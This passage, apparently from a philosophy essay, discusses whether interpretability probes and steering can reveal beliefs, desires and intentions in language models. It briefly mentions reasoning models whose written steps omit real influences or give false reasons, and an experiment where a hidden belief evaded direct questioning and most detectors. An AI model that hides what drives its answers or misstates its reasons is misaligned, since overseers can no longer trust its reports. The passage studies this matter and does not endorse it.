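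A reasoning model's written steps look more like a thought log, since they are in sentences and often mention goals. But the steps sometimes omit what really influenced an answer, or include a false reason for it. Chalmers expected thought logging to take decades.

### Looking for desires and intentions

Researchers have done much less work on desire than on belief. Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude made it talk about the bridge, but this doesn't show that Claude had any desire involving the bridge. Similarly, a tune stuck in Ana's head can make her hum without her wanting to hear it.

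To identify a desire, we would need to change what an agent aims at without changing what it expects. Suppose we find one state in the coding agent that might be its credence in the program and another that might be its desire for points. Lowering the credence from 0.8 to 0.5 should reduce the loss at which it stops shipping from 4 points to 1, and should make it willing to give up more points for an early check when the loss is 1. Weakening the desire should make it care less about both decisions but leave its credence at 0.8. If we couldn't produce these separate effects, we would have little reason to call one state a belief and the other a desire.

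Friedman and Duede mention a longer list of signs of desire, which Cappelen and Dever take from the philosopher Timothy Schroeder. It includes taking pleasure in getting what one wants, thinking it good, and noticing information about it. We might test the last by looking inside the system, but Friedman and Duede expect we would also have to see what the system does when it has to choose between things it might want.

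The evidence on intentions is more specific. Friedman and Duede discuss work by Iwan Williams (not the Williams who wrote about Karl's bubble) on two kinds of internal state. The first is a function vector, a pattern of activity that researchers can extract by showing a model several examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. This pattern makes the model do the same task on a new prompt. The second is a feature that represents a word the model has yet to write, like the one for "rabbit" in the rhyming experiment.

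Williams thinks these states resemble intentions in some ways. They steer the output, can be abstract, and can concern words at least ten steps ahead. But an intention also involves commitment. If Ana has decided to take the bus, she normally stops considering the train. When the model has settled on one rhyme, though, other possible rhymes still influence the line it writes. Williams concludes that if the states are intentions, they are different from ours.

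Friedman and Duede reply that sensible people keep a backup plan. Ana might choose a bus stop near the station in case the bus doesn't come. That is fair, but a backup plan has a particular role, which we could test for. If we block the chosen rhyme, the model should switch to the other one and finish a sensible line. If the other rhyme only makes the line worse and never serves as a replacement, it looks more like interference than a plan.

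### Whether a probe can tell belief from acceptance

Friedman and Duede mainly object that a probe can't distinguish belief from similar states. Acceptance, such as Ana's assumption of rain when she hires a tent, also guides action, has to be fairly coherent, and can concern any subject, so it could meet many of the requirements on Herrmann and Levinstein's list. To tell acceptance from belief, we have to vary the evidence or the stakes, and probing isolated sentences doesn't do that. Friedman and Duede compare looking only at internal states to studying an ostrich feather in isolation, which would never suggest that birds can fly.

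Even the undemanding kind of belief that Grzankowski and his colleagues describe requires an inner state, and good answers alone can't establish that a model has it. This is the best reason to look beyond behaviour. If a model has learned a separate response for each familiar question, we should expect it to fail on unfamiliar ones, but we may not have thought of the questions that would reveal this.

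The objection works against probes tested only on lists of isolated sentences, but less well against reading the same state during a behavioural test. Suppose a probe indicates that our agent gives the program a good chance of passing, and we multiply both the gain and the loss by 1,000. If the agent stops relying on the claim while the probe's reading stays the same, it may have been accepting a stronger claim than it believed. Before drawing that conclusion, we would have to show that the probe tracks the agent's credence in other tasks, and that changing the state changes the agent's choices.

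We have to learn from behaviour what role to look for, but we can't always learn from it what occupies that role. In Cooney and colleagues' experiment, the French translation revealed the hidden belief when the direct answer and most of the detectors didn't. When a probe's result conflicts with a wide range of behaviour, we should usually doubt the probe, because we had to calibrate it against behaviour or known facts. Failing to find a state is weak evidence that a system has no belief. Poulis and colleagues point out that truth might be spread across a network in a form that a simple probe can't read, and Lewis thought that even a person's beliefs might have no separate parts.
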